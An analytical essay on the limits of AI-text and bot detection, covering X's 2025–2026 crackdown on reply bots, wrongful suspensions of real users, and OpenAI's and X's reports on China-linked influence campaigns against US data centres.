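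Platforms and AI companies can also get around the limit by using information beyond a text's ordinary wording. A watermark deliberately increases the total variation distance between AI and human text. Krishna and colleagues proposed that an AI company store everything its model writes and search the collection for texts close in meaning to the one being checked. In a collection of 15 million texts, the search found 80% to 97% of paraphrased passages at a 1% false positive rate. Sadasivan and colleagues later reduced its accuracy to below 60% by paraphrasing repeatedly. They also object that storing conversations threatens users' privacy.

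### What more posts can reveal

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but object to applying it to one text at a time. A social media account usually has many posts. If they all come from the same source, small differences add up, and the TV between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows. The number needed is roughly proportional to

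(1 / TV²) × log[1 / (1 − desired AUC)]

Suppose a detector flags 60% of AI posts and 40% of human ones, a difference of 0.2. It would be almost useless on a single post. But if its errors are independent across posts and it labels an account by majority vote over 101 of them, it will be right about 98% of the time. If the difference were 0.1, the detector would need about 400 posts to do as well.

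In an experiment with early models, using two texts instead of one raised a simple classifier's AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. Using more texts also improved detection in the later results on imitated authors, where the AI-written text was much better disguised.

An operator can respond by posting less. The 13 accounts that survived in the Zurich experiment on Reddit each averaged about one comment a day, so a platform whose detector needed 50 comments from an account would have had to wait six to nine weeks. By then, the account might have achieved its purpose. Pooling posts from accounts that seem connected would shorten the wait, but the platform would first have to find the connection.

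The argument of Chakraborty and colleagues requires that some difference between AI and human text remains and that the posts come from one source, but an operator could mix models or add human-written posts. If the posts resemble one another, each provides less new evidence and the platform needs more of them. The calculation also assumes the best possible detector, which has the exact probability that a person or the AI model would write each text. In the experiments on tweets, even a detector trained on data from a closely related model did noticeably worse.

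The calculation treats human text as one distribution, but each account's posts come from one person with their own writing habits. If someone's ordinary style resembles AI writing, the detector will make the same mistake on post after post, and more posts will increase its confidence in the wrong answer. This may partly explain why a classifier in the fox8 study flagged so many ordinary accounts even after averaging its scores over all their tweets.

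### When innocent people write with AI

The 2004 model holds the innocent class fixed while the operator changes the malicious one. That assumption was reasonable for legitimate email over a few months but is much less so for AI-written text, because many people now use the same language models as the operators, as the rise in AI-writing scores on LinkedIn suggests.

Some of the rise may come from people who write unaided but have picked up phrases from AI text. A detector's score cannot distinguish this from AI use, so the detector can wrongly flag these writers.

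Suppose 500 of 10,000 accounts are AI-operated. A detector flags 95% of accounts whose posts contain AI writing and 1% of the others. The table shows what happens if a fifth of the real people start editing their posts with AI.

| Result | No people use AI | 20% of people use AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI-operated accounts flagged | 475 of 500 | 475 of 500 |
| People flagged | 95 of 9,500 | 1,881 of 9,500 |
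| Share of flagged accounts that are AI-operated | 83% | 20% |

The detector recognises AI writing as well as before, but AI writing is now much weaker evidence that an account is AI-operated. Its log-odds have fallen from about 4.6 to 1.6. If the platform corrects the weight, every AI-operated account's score drops by 3.0 without any effort from the operator. A bot in the worked example lowered its score by only slightly more when it removed its repeated wording. If the platform keeps the old weight, it will flag almost 1,800 more people.

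This problem arises even though the operator has changed nothing, so modelling the operator's next move would not solve it. The platform needs current examples of innocent writing, which have become hard to collect. Dawkins and colleagues used only human tweets from before March 2022, which keeps the labels reliable but, as with the fox8 data, leaves out how people write now.

The labels "human" and "AI" may no longer be adequate. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) describes recent benchmarks that contain human texts edited by AI to varying degrees. One of them, APT-Eval, has 15,000 such texts. *CrisisFake* (2026) includes joint writing by people and AI in its tests of short posts about disasters. Jabarian and Imas note that an institution may welcome some uses of AI, such as correcting grammar, but find them difficult to distinguish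 from others. A platform that only wants to know whether a person runs the account has even less reason to penalise someone for using AI to correct their grammar.

People who write in a second language face a particular risk of having their own work flagged as AI-written. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026), a case study, suggests that their academic prose relies on recurring expressions that make it more predictable, and predictability is one of the main signs that detectors look for. They also have good reason to use AI for help with grammar, which can make their writing look suspicious too.

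Many robustness tests would miss such errors because they alter only the AI texts. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tests both human and AI texts, and reports false accusations as well as missed AI text. It advises against using detectors to punish or monitor individuals. Dugan and colleagues opposed disciplinary uses in 2024, when detectors were much less accurate. Their objection still applies to better detectors, because even a correct result cannot show whether a person wrote the first draft, approved the final version or had nothing to do with the post.

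## X against reply bots, 2025–2026

X's campaign against reply bots is closer to the repeated game of 2004 than any laboratory test is, because X and the bot operators responded to each other's moves for more than a year. A reply bot is an account that automatically answers strangers' posts, now often with text from a language model. Willison (2026), a software developer, described the typical reply as a banal comment with a question attached, and found that the software that produces such replies is called "reply guy tools".

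Much of the public record comes from posts by Nikita Bier, X's head of product until August 2026. Cubbins (2026) reports that Bier called one set of measures "Iron Slopdome". His posts call for some caution because his claims about growth did not always match X's official figures, as Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Head of Product at X steps down*.

Bier said that most of the accounts X removed in one sweep in July 2026 had posted about AI to build an audience and attract paid promotion offers from AI companies. He said 99.99% of all spam on X was economically motivated, although X reported a Chinese bot farm a month later, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. For operators who want money, the value of evading detection is roughly what an account can earn before X suspends it, so the 2004 model should fit them well.

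### A year of enforcement

In October 2025, Bier announced that X had removed 1.7 million reply-spam bots in a week, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s X cracks down on 1.7 million spam bots* (2025) reports. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk X Removes 1.7 Million Spam Bots* adds that X did not reveal how it had found them.

X then targeted the tools operators used. *80% of Crypto Is Bots* (Okoth, 2026) reports that in January 2026 X cut off "InfoFi" apps, which rewarded people for posting on X. In February, Bier warned that if no human was "tapping on the screen", X would probably suspend the account and all associated accounts, even if the owner was only experimenting. Social Media Today quotes him advising developers to wait before connecting bots, or to use X's official developer interface if they had to connect them.

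On 23 February, X restricted that interface as well. Cubbins explains that software could reply to a post only if the post's author had mentioned or quoted its account. X still allowed automated original posts, and enterprise customers and public utility apps were exempt from the limit.

In late March, Bier said that Japan received more reply spam than any other country. By April, most of his product team was working on spam. According to *X may continue its ban wave* (2026), users began reporting sudden drops in their follower counts around 5 April. On 9 April, Bier said that X was suspending 208 bot accounts a minute, Social Media Today reports. In May, X cut the daily limit for non-paying users from 2,400 posts to 50 original posts and 200 replies, according to Social Media Today.

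On about 24 July, Bier announced that X had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) quotes one user who welcomed the removal but still saw so many automated replies that it felt as though "millions more" accounts were left. Bier stepped down in early August and stayed on as an adviser. In October, X introduced a liveness check, which asks for proof that a person is using a suspect account.

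### What the removal counts measure

X has published neither its error rates nor an estimate of how many reply bots it missed, so its removal counts are weak evidence of how well its detectors work. The counts are also hard to compare. The 1.7 million accounts removed in a week in October come to about 169 a minute, so the April rate was only about a quarter higher. At the April rate, X would have needed less than three and a half hours to remove the 42,000 accounts it announced removing in July.

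X told British MPs that it had suspended about 800 million accounts in 12 months for manipulation and spam, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). That averages about 1,500 a minute, seven times the rate of the April purge. The total presumably includes many accounts that X stopped before they did much, while Bier was counting bots that were already replying to people. X also told the MPs that attempts at manipulation had not subsided, according to Bitdefender.

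A high suspension count can even be a sign of failure. If operators replace every suspended account within a day, X could suspend 300,000 accounts a day forever without reducing the number in use. The University of Cambridge puts the average price of an X phone verification at about 10 cents, so the codes for 42,000 new accounts would cost only about $4,200. But operators would also lose the old accounts' followers and history, which may be worth far more than the codes.

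### Forty changes in six months

During the July sweep, Bier described a small group of spammers who had kept changing strategy for six months. One of them, whom he identified by the line "This guy is a great trader", had changed methods 40 times, each time after X blocked the previous one. Bier also said X now responded within 12 to 18 hours, while the same problem "would fester for months" at the old Twitter. Montti quotes both posts.

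Forty changes in six months averages one every four and a half days, or about 110 hours. That interval includes the time X took to block a method and the time the spammer took to start the next one. The table shows how the spammer's active time depends on the split, assuming the spammer used one method at a time.

| Time until X blocked each method | Time until the next method began | Share of the six months spent active |
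|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 98 hours | 11% |
| 18 hours | 92 hours | 16% |
| 2 days | 62 hours | 44% |
| 4 days | 14 hours | 87% |

If X had blocked every method within 18 hours, the spammer would have been active at most about a sixth of the time and would have needed nearly four days to prepare each change. That fits poorly with Bier's description of someone so fast that the spammers might have been "sitting right next to us". Many of the methods probably lasted longer than 18 hours. Bier's figure for the response time is from July, after X had moved most of its product team to the problem, and X may have responded much more slowly in the spring.

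The figure also depends on when X starts counting. If it counts from when it notices a method, spammers could use that method for days beforehand and X could still report an 18-hour response. To settle this, X would have to publish when the first spam reply using each method appeared and when it blocked the method.

A faster response does reduce what each method earns. A new method is worth developing if

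income per hour × hours until X blocks it > cost of developing it

Cutting the time until a block from two months to 18 hours reduces the left-hand side by a factor of 80. The spammer continued, so either new methods must have taken little effort or money, or the first hours must have been very profitable. Both are plausible. Cubbins notes that automated replies used to appear within seconds of a popular post, when they could reach the most readers, and a language model can generate any number of new replies. Other spammers may have given up when X became faster, consistent with the third prediction, but Bier had no reason to mention them, and X has not said how many there were.

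X seems to have relied more on reacting quickly than on anticipating disguises. Bier said his team was "standing by waiting for their next move". He also called the team ten times more proactive than before, but he described X blocking each method after it appeared. That resembles retraining, so it is not evidence for the fourth prediction.

Bier joked that X might as well hire the spammers, because they knew its code as well as his team did. The 2004 model similarly assumes that each side knows the other's methods. However, an operator could tell whether X had found its current method without seeing any code, by checking whether its replies were blocked or stayed up. Facebook hid its blocking from suspected phishers. Bier, by contrast, publicly announced that X had blocked a method the day before, although a spammer whose accounts were disappearing would probably have noticed anyway.

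### New tricks or old ones?

The fifth prediction is that old tricks return after the platform stops penalising them, so a long series of moves and countermoves is not enough to confirm it. Bier called some of the 40 methods creative, which suggests that they were new, but he did not list the methods.

The spammer had a good reason to keep finding new methods. Unlike the filter in the 2004 simulation, whose payoff alternated as old words became useful again, X can leave its old rules running when it adds new ones. A spammer who went back to an earlier method would then lose the accounts immediately.

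Each rule kept in place may also catch some innocent people. SpamAssassin's developers deleted old rules, and some older tactics then seemed to return. If X also retires rules to reduce false positives, cycling could begin later, even if none of the first 40 changes was a repeat.

A spammer's new method may only be a new combination of features the platform already measures. Six yes-or-no features allow 64 combinations, so a spammer could change method 40 times without repeating one. The 2004 game covers such changes, but not a trick that forces the platform to measure something new. One possible example came up in July, when a user told Bier that many spammers had begun to use some kind of reply involving Grok, X's own AI model. Bier answered that X had blocked "the Grok one" the day before. Blocking it may have required X to look at something its other rules ignored.

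A dated log of the 40 methods would answer the question if it recorded, for each method, which features changed, when X began to block it and whether X later relaxed the rule. If old methods returned mainly after X relaxed the rules against them, that would be cycling. If they rarely returned and X kept having to measure new features, the contest would look more like the one Fawcett described in email, where filter developers put their effort into generating features. If old methods returned while the rules against them were still in force, that would suggest that operators were careless or were testing whether X was still checking.

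Outsiders could build part of this log by saving the replies to popular accounts as they appear, since a suspended account's posts soon become unavailable. The saved replies would show changes in wording, timing and account age, but not changes of device or network address.

The sales pitch may have changed less than the methods. In May 2025, Byline Times (2025) published a writer's account of accounts that instantly posted dozens of replies praising a supposed crypto trader, then blocked the writer. This was more than a year before Bier described the "great trader" spammer, and nobody has shown that the same operator was behind both. But the pitch makes the money, so the theory predicts that an operator would give it up last, just as drug spammers kept naming the drugs they sold.

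### Changing costs and gains instead of the detector

In the 2004 game, the platform can only label accounts. X also took several measures that would have hindered operators even if its detectors had stayed the same.

| Date (2026) | Move | Effect on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| January | Cut off apps that rewarded people for posting | Lowers the income from an account |
| February | Limited automated replies through the developer interface | Makes posting harder to automate |
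| April, in testing | Let authors restrict replies to people within two steps of them in the network | Reduces the number of posts an account can answer |
| May | Capped replies from non-paying accounts | Requires more accounts, or paid ones |
| July | Stopped paying users who repeatedly solicit engagement | Lowers the income from an account |
| October | Asked suspect accounts to prove that a person was present | Adds human work |

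In the worked example, the detector caught none of the 1,000 bots after AI made repeated wording easy to remove. Suppose the platform now reduces the value of passing from 4 to 1.5 without changing the detector. Bots with all four features would have to spend 2.5 on a disguise, and bots with every feature except repeated wording would have to spend 2, so neither group would gain from it. The detector would then catch 240 bots and still wrongly flag only 38 people. If the value of passing fell below 0.5, no disguise would be worthwhile and the detector would catch 562 bots, as many as it did before anyone reacted.

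X made punishment harsher by threatening to suspend all associated accounts. Operators have more to lose if they are caught, so those who stay in business have a reason to spend more on disguise. The threat may still drive others out of business, an option that the 2004 model does not include.

#### Payouts

In March, Bier predicted that the financial incentive to spam would "decline enormously" within 30 days and soon become negative. The July sweep suggests he was too optimistic. X can change its own payments, but the operators of those 42,000 accounts were hoping for promotion deals with AI companies, and X does not control what outside companies pay for a large audience.

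X continued to adjust its payouts in July. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that users who asked for engagement three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replied, would lose their share of revenue and might face suspension. X also redirected earnings from copied posts to the original uploader, and said it had detected 1.5 million such posts in one payment cycle. These rules also depend on detectors, namely Grok and a system for finding duplicates. But X can act on weaker evidence because a user wrongly flagged loses some income rather than the whole account.

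#### Access

Bier described February's limit on automated replies as closing "the front door". Cubbins expected scripts that used the developer interface for instant replies to fail completely. Five months later, X found 42,000 accounts automating replies with chatbots. X has not said how they were posting, so it is unclear whether their operators had avoided the developer interface or X had failed to enforce the limit. The limit also affected harmless software that sent unrequested replies, and nobody outside X can tell how much of the traffic came from it.

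The cap of 200 replies a day may cost operators less than it seems. An operator needs 500 non-paying accounts to post 100,000 replies a day, and phone verifications for them would cost about $50. If the old limit of 2,400 posts a day included replies, 42 accounts would have been enough. The larger number matters more for detection than for the budget, because 500 accounts under one operator give X many more chances to notice something they share.

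Restricting who may reply works even against a bot that no detector can recognise. Okoth describes a setting that admits an author's followers and the followers of those followers, which X had been testing with subscribers to its most expensive plan. How well the setting works depends on who decides to create the link between accounts, since operators control only whom their own accounts follow. The setting also shuts out strangers with something useful to say, and Okoth says operators might adapt to it.

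X took a similar approach to ranking replies. Social Media Today reports that it introduced a downvote for bad replies but limited it to paying subscribers so that bots could not manipulate the results. A reply that few people see is worth less to the operator, even if the account survives. However, operators can also buy subscriptions, and users worried that groups would downvote opinions they disliked.

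### "No technology in the world"

On 5 April, Bier said "no technology in the world" could ever fix the spam replies a crypto account receives, because 80% of crypto "is simply bots". He said restricting replies was the only solution. According to DigitalToday, he also admitted more broadly that tools and algorithms alone can hardly tell bots from real users at scale. In Okoth's quotes, however, Bier was talking only about crypto. Okoth inferred the point about scale, reasoning that if 80% of crypto accounts were bots, no filter could separate them from people without harming real accounts.

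A higher base rate of bots makes a detector's flags more reliable. The detector from the earlier example catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people. Among 10,000 crypto accounts, 80% of them bots, it would flag 7,200 bots and 100 people, so almost 99% of its flags would be right. With a base rate of 5%, fewer than half were right.

The detector misses 800 bots, which make up 30% of the 2,700 accounts that remain. If each bot replies ten times as often as a person, bots still write about 81% of the replies. Bier's pessimism about crypto replies is therefore reasonable even if X has a good detector, provided that his 80% figure, for which he gave no data, is about right.

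X was also preparing to lock accounts that posted about crypto for the first time until their owners verified their identity. This makes sense as a defense against stolen accounts, whose new owners often post about different topics. But it also treats an innocent interest as a warning sign, much as Facebook's experimental spam detector did with links. The harm is smaller because a person can pass the check, but everyone who starts posting about crypto would have to take it.

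### People whom X mistook for bots

In March 2026, many users complained that X had suspended them for "inauthentic behaviors" when they had only liked or reposted things. Some had private accounts that they barely used. Bier said that a bug in a new spam filter had falsely flagged some accounts for about 12 hours, and that X had reinstated 99% of them (PiunikaWeb, 2026). He did not say how many accounts were affected, or whether the other 1% were bots.

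The bug does not explain all the complaints. One user had been locked out of an account with 249,000 followers for more than four months, since well before the 12 hours when the new filter malfunctioned. Others had their appeals rejected within seconds, which suggests that no person had read them.

PiunikaWeb reviewed posts by users who had tried to recover their profiles and found that several succeeded at about the fifth appeal, some after X had told them it could not restore the account. One person had sent 23 appeals and was still waiting. These users chose to post about their experience, so their reports don't show how often appeals succeed. But if X reverses a decision after four rejections on the same facts, the earlier reviews were not reliable. Such a system also favours persistence over innocence, because a person may give up after one rejection, while a spammer with hundreds of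 accounts has a financial reason to keep trying.

In May, X began to block more ordinary users from posting or replying, with a message that their request "looks like it might be automated". Cubbins notes that the message is more than a decade old. Very active accounts seemed most at risk. The July sweep also caught at least one person by mistake, a crypto commentator who requested a review and got the account back about 12 hours later.

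None of this establishes an error rate. At 208 suspensions a minute, X would wrongly suspend about 3,000 people a day if just 1% of its suspensions were mistaken. An independent audit of a random sample of suspended accounts could estimate the actual error rate, since X still holds the data behind each decision.

Outside tests can measure how often platforms miss fake accounts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), by NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, assesses how well platforms block the creation of fake accounts, remove existing ones and respond to reports. Its researchers study inauthentic engagement that is for sale, so they know which activity is fake without relying on a platform's own detector. Applying the same approach to reply bots before and after each of X's changes would show whether the campaign reduced them.

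### Proving that a person is there

X's October 2026 liveness check gives the company an alternative to suspending accounts. When X's systems flag an account as possibly automated, the user must submit a selfie video or unlock the device with Face ID or Touch ID (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). X also planned to let users wave a hand at the camera instead.

A detector still selects the accounts to check, but it can use a lower threshold because a mistake does less harm. If the harm of wrongly asking someone for a selfie is set at 0.5, instead of the 10 for a wrongful ban in the worked example, the required odds fall from 5.5 to 0.75. The disguised bot that kept only its instant replies and its lack of established followers had odds of about 1 to 1 under the unaware detector, which is too low for a ban but enough for a check. The platform would also have to check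 the 73 people in every 9,000 who show the same pattern.

As with Reddit's checks, an operator with a few employees could pass this check and then switch the automation back on. It should work best against large numbers of cheap accounts, like those X removed in July. Repeating the check at unpredictable times would raise operators' costs, but it would also be more of a nuisance to people who post a lot.

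X permits some AI-operated accounts, including the Grok bot accounts it has launched for businesses. Hutchinson suggests these may have made the bot problem worse. X knows which accounts it has authorised, so it can exempt them from its detectors. But the people they reply to may find it harder to tell permitted bots from prohibited ones, which would make their spam reports less useful as training labels.

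## The data-centre influence campaigns of 2026: what an AI company sees and a platform does not

Most of the reply bots that X removed were meant to make money. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and X each reported on suspected Chinese accounts with a political aim, which posted against building AI data centres in the United States. OpenAI published its findings on 10 June, after banning the ChatGPT accounts behind some of the posts. On 27 August, X announced that it had found a bot farm (a large set of fake accounts), a small part of which posted on the same subject.

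### What each company reported

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls the first of two campaigns "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators asked ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese for short English comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. They also asked for comic strips about a power grid operator's capacity auction, which sets the price of guaranteeing future electricity supply. Accounts on X posted the results with hashtags such as #capacityauction and links to real news stories.

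OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so the operators used VPNs to hide their location. But they also had ChatGPT edit their internal work reports, which discussed how to build believable personas and keep platforms from noticing that the accounts were coordinated. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. People wrote the requests to ChatGPT, so the accounts may have been only partly AI-operated, like those in the Zurich experiment.

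X said much less in its statement, which Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* quotes at length. X described about 200,000 accounts and said 200 of them were posting "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate" about AI and energy policy.

| | OpenAI, June | X, August |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A cluster of ChatGPT accounts, number not given | About 200,000 accounts, 200 of them on this subject |
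| Evidence of a link to China | Language of the prompts, VPNs, uploaded work reports | None given |
| Likely operator | A contractor for provincial governments | None named |
| Reach | No evidence that the posts spread beyond the operation | No figures |

The 200 accounts were 0.1% of the farm. DiResta asks in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* what the other 199,800 were doing, and whether the 200 were a dedicated campaign or one theme in a much larger spam operation. DiResta used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre to which platforms gave data on accounts they had removed.

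### Were they the same operators?

X's and OpenAI's findings probably overlap, though neither company has said so. Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, noticed the hashtag "capacityauction" in X's screenshots and searched for it in data from suspended accounts. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search returned 90 posts, all from January. OpenAI had named the same hashtag and dated the work of the operators it found to the past winter, as Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports. Both sets of posts combined news about the auction with AI-generated cartoons about household electricity bills. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* adds that the bots probably used ChatGPT for their images.

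DiResta also thinks that OpenAI had exposed part of the same network. But two contractors with the same client might have used the same hashtag, so the match is better evidence of a shared campaign than a shared operator. It also doesn't show who ran the rest of the farm.

The posts seem to have reached almost nobody. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement, each of which had posted two or three times before X suspended it. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said. But those 59 are less than a third of the 200 accounts, and a search for one hashtag would miss accounts that didn't use it, so the others may have reached more people. X's announcement, by contrast, had 3.2 million views by the beginning of September.

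In June, before X's announcement, Linvill told NPR that his team had not found much evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort, although the posts were already five months old. As with fox8, an outsider could find the accounts easily once somebody supplied the right search term.

### Doubts about the attribution

Sceptics mostly accept that the accounts existed, but question who directed them and whether they mattered. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, describes small organisations that happen to be based in China and run ineffective bot farms. He thinks the Communist Party probably didn't direct them, given how they behaved. OpenAI's description is compatible with this, since a provincial client could have ordered the posts without any decision in Beijing.

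Technical evidence often cannot establish who is behind a network. DiResta explains that IP addresses, devices and login patterns may convince a platform that a network operates from China without showing who runs it or whether the government directs it. An AI company has similar difficulties. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an earlier operation whose accounts resembled "Spamouflage", a long-running pro-China network, but OpenAI found no technical links between the two.

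Both companies also have a stake in data centres. Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, points out that the AI businesses of X's owner, Elon Musk, rely on them. The Next Web (2026) notes that OpenAI is pushing for more data centres and benefits if opposition looks partly foreign. OpenAI's finding that the posts had little effect is more credible because it runs against that interest. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that "the debate existed already".

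Independent monitoring by Graphika, a social media analytics company, found something similar. Graphika had tracked opposition to data centres for a year on platforms including Facebook, Bluesky and TikTok. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that the company had seen no organised foreign campaign, with two exceptions. One was a network with AI-generated avatars that occasionally mentioned US technology companies. The other was a group of Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that published AI-generated images opposing data centres and may have existed only to make money. The same image can therefore come from a political operator, a commercial operator or a sincere opponent.

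### Why the opinion itself is poor evidence

Walker cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. Suppose that 61% of the people who post about data centres oppose them, and that every bot posting about them does. Opposition would then add log(1/0.61), or about 0.5, to the log-odds that an account is a bot, raising the probability from 5% to only 8%. A detector that gave opposition much more weight would mostly flag real opponents.

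Checking whether the posts are true would not help much either. The security company Alethea published an analysis of foreign posts about data centres. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, found that nearly all the examples in Alethea's analysis translated, reposted or reframed the work of American journalists and researchers. For instance, some apparently pro-Russian accounts had shared thermal images from a PBS broadcast. Alethea did not dispute this, and said that foreign actors often do not need to invent falsehoods.

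People can make the same mistake without a detector. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a planned Utah data centre, accused a local nonprofit and a consultancy of working for the Chinese government. He later said he had no evidence, and now faces a defamation lawsuit.

### Two detectors with different features

An AI company can see the prompts, the language they are in, any files the operator uploads and the logins to its own service. The times of the requests could also reveal working hours, although OpenAI's report does not mention them. The platform sees the finished posts, the devices that log in to the accounts and the connections between them. If both companies run detectors, the operator's problem from the 2004 game gains a second constraint:

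minimise the total cost of the changes

subject to: fall in the platform's score ≥ the platform's gap, and fall in the AI company's score ≥ the AI company's gap

Evading both the AI company and the platform takes at least as much effort as evading the platform alone. If no change helps against both detectors, it takes as much effort as the two separate disguises combined. For example, rewording a post doesn't change the language of the prompt, and using a VPN for ChatGPT doesn't change who follows an account on X.

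Some disguises may create new evidence. The operators of OpenAI's second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", told ChatGPT to put only President Trump in their cartoons and to leave out China and its leader, Xi Jinping. This instruction removed a clue to their origin from the posts but gave OpenAI another. They may also have had their own reasons for not caricaturing Xi. Personas work in a similar way. The data-centre operators also posed as Chinese immigrants in the US, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. These personas look like unrelated people on a platform, but an AI company may see the same few users asking for all of them.

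In the worked example, once removing repeated wording cost only 0.5, every bot could pass for less than the 4 that passing is worth. If hiding from the AI company added more than 1.5 to that cost for each bot, passing would cost a bot with all four features more than 4. The platform would then again catch 168 of 1,000 bots without changing its detector.

The added cost could be much smaller, because one VPN subscription can serve thousands of accounts. But when the AI company bans a user, it interrupts every persona that depended on that user. The company can also refuse individual requests. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, for the data-centre operators. In an earlier case, it refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused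 to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

The operators of the data-centre campaigns hid their location, which OpenAI's access rules depend on, but wrote their prompts in Chinese. This fits the prediction that operators change only what a detector penalises. However, OpenAI has not said which clue first led it to them, and they may have preferred to work in their own language.

#### Where the two views meet

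An AI company still has to find out what happened to the text it produced. In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a user whose tactics OpenAI had matched to online activity by searching public sources. In the Tech and Tariffs case, OpenAI connected the campaign to accounts on X that falsely claimed someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company could not have found them from its own records. But they repeatedly promoted accounts that had, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other.

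These cases show that an AI company can add to what a platform knows, but they are weak evidence that this leads to more suspensions. X appears to have acted independently of OpenAI when it suspended the accounts that quoted that post. Linvill thinks X probably also removed the data-centre accounts before they could gain a following, which suggests X acted well before OpenAI published anything. OpenAI's main contribution was to explain who was probably behind the posts and how they worked.

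### Open models and voluntary sharing

An operator who downloads a model and runs it privately leaves no prompts for an AI company to inspect. OpenAI reports that China's strategy of "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese models of this kind, and says it does not know why these two campaigns used ChatGPT instead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says operators may also use different models at different stages, in which case each company sees only part of the operation.

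A low-cost alternative limits how much the AI company can raise the operator's costs. If a downloaded model could remove the repeated wording at a cost of 1 in the worked example, no operator would accept a higher cost to keep using a monitored model. The lowest-cost disguise for the bot with all four features would then cost 3, and the platform would again catch none of the bots. AI companies may therefore be catching the operators who did not bother to switch, just as the labelled accounts in the fox8 data came from careless operators.

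Sharing evidence is also voluntary. DiResta finds the gap of nearly three months between the two announcements remarkable, since platforms used to talk to each other about such networks. She cites a Washington Post report that X had largely withdrawn from industry information-sharing by early 2024. That spring, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*, X and TikTok seemed slow to act on leads that Meta had published. X suspended 81 accounts from a China-linked network about 12 days after press coverage, and five of the 90 that Meta had identified were still active in late April. In the data-centre case, the delay may have affected what the public knew more than how long the accounts stayed active.

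### When a government pays

A spammer who reaches no readers earns nothing and should eventually give up, but operators with political clients may keep going. In 2022, Twitter gave researchers data on six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections, three of which it had linked to China and three to Iran. DiResta reports that 592,333 of their 705,864 tweets, or 84%, received no likes. She says most Chinese influence operations of the past seven years have had the same problem. Spamouflage got its name because it mixed political posts with random videos and pictures, much as email spammers padded their messages with innocent words. Michigan Public (2023) reported that it was still active four years after researchers began tracking it in 2019.

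This persistence does not necessarily contradict the stopping rule. If a client pays for every post, whether or not anyone sees it, the contractor earns the fee even if the platform catches the account. The fee then does not change the value of passing, so it gives the contractor a reason to keep posting but not to spend more on disguise. If the client pays only for accounts that survive, the fee raises the value of passing, and the contractor should spend more on disguise than a spammer would.

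There are signs of both arrangements. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a case from June 2025 in which operators generated posts in bulk and also used ChatGPT to draft internal performance reviews. A contractor judged by output might well produce 90 posts that nobody reads. But the data-centre operators' work reports emphasised keeping accounts alive for the long term, which suggests that someone valued survival. The operators may have planned more than they carried out, or their careful accounts may be the ones nobody has found. To test the third prediction on such operators, a researcher would need to know what their clients pay for, and neither OpenAI nor X has published any evidence of that.
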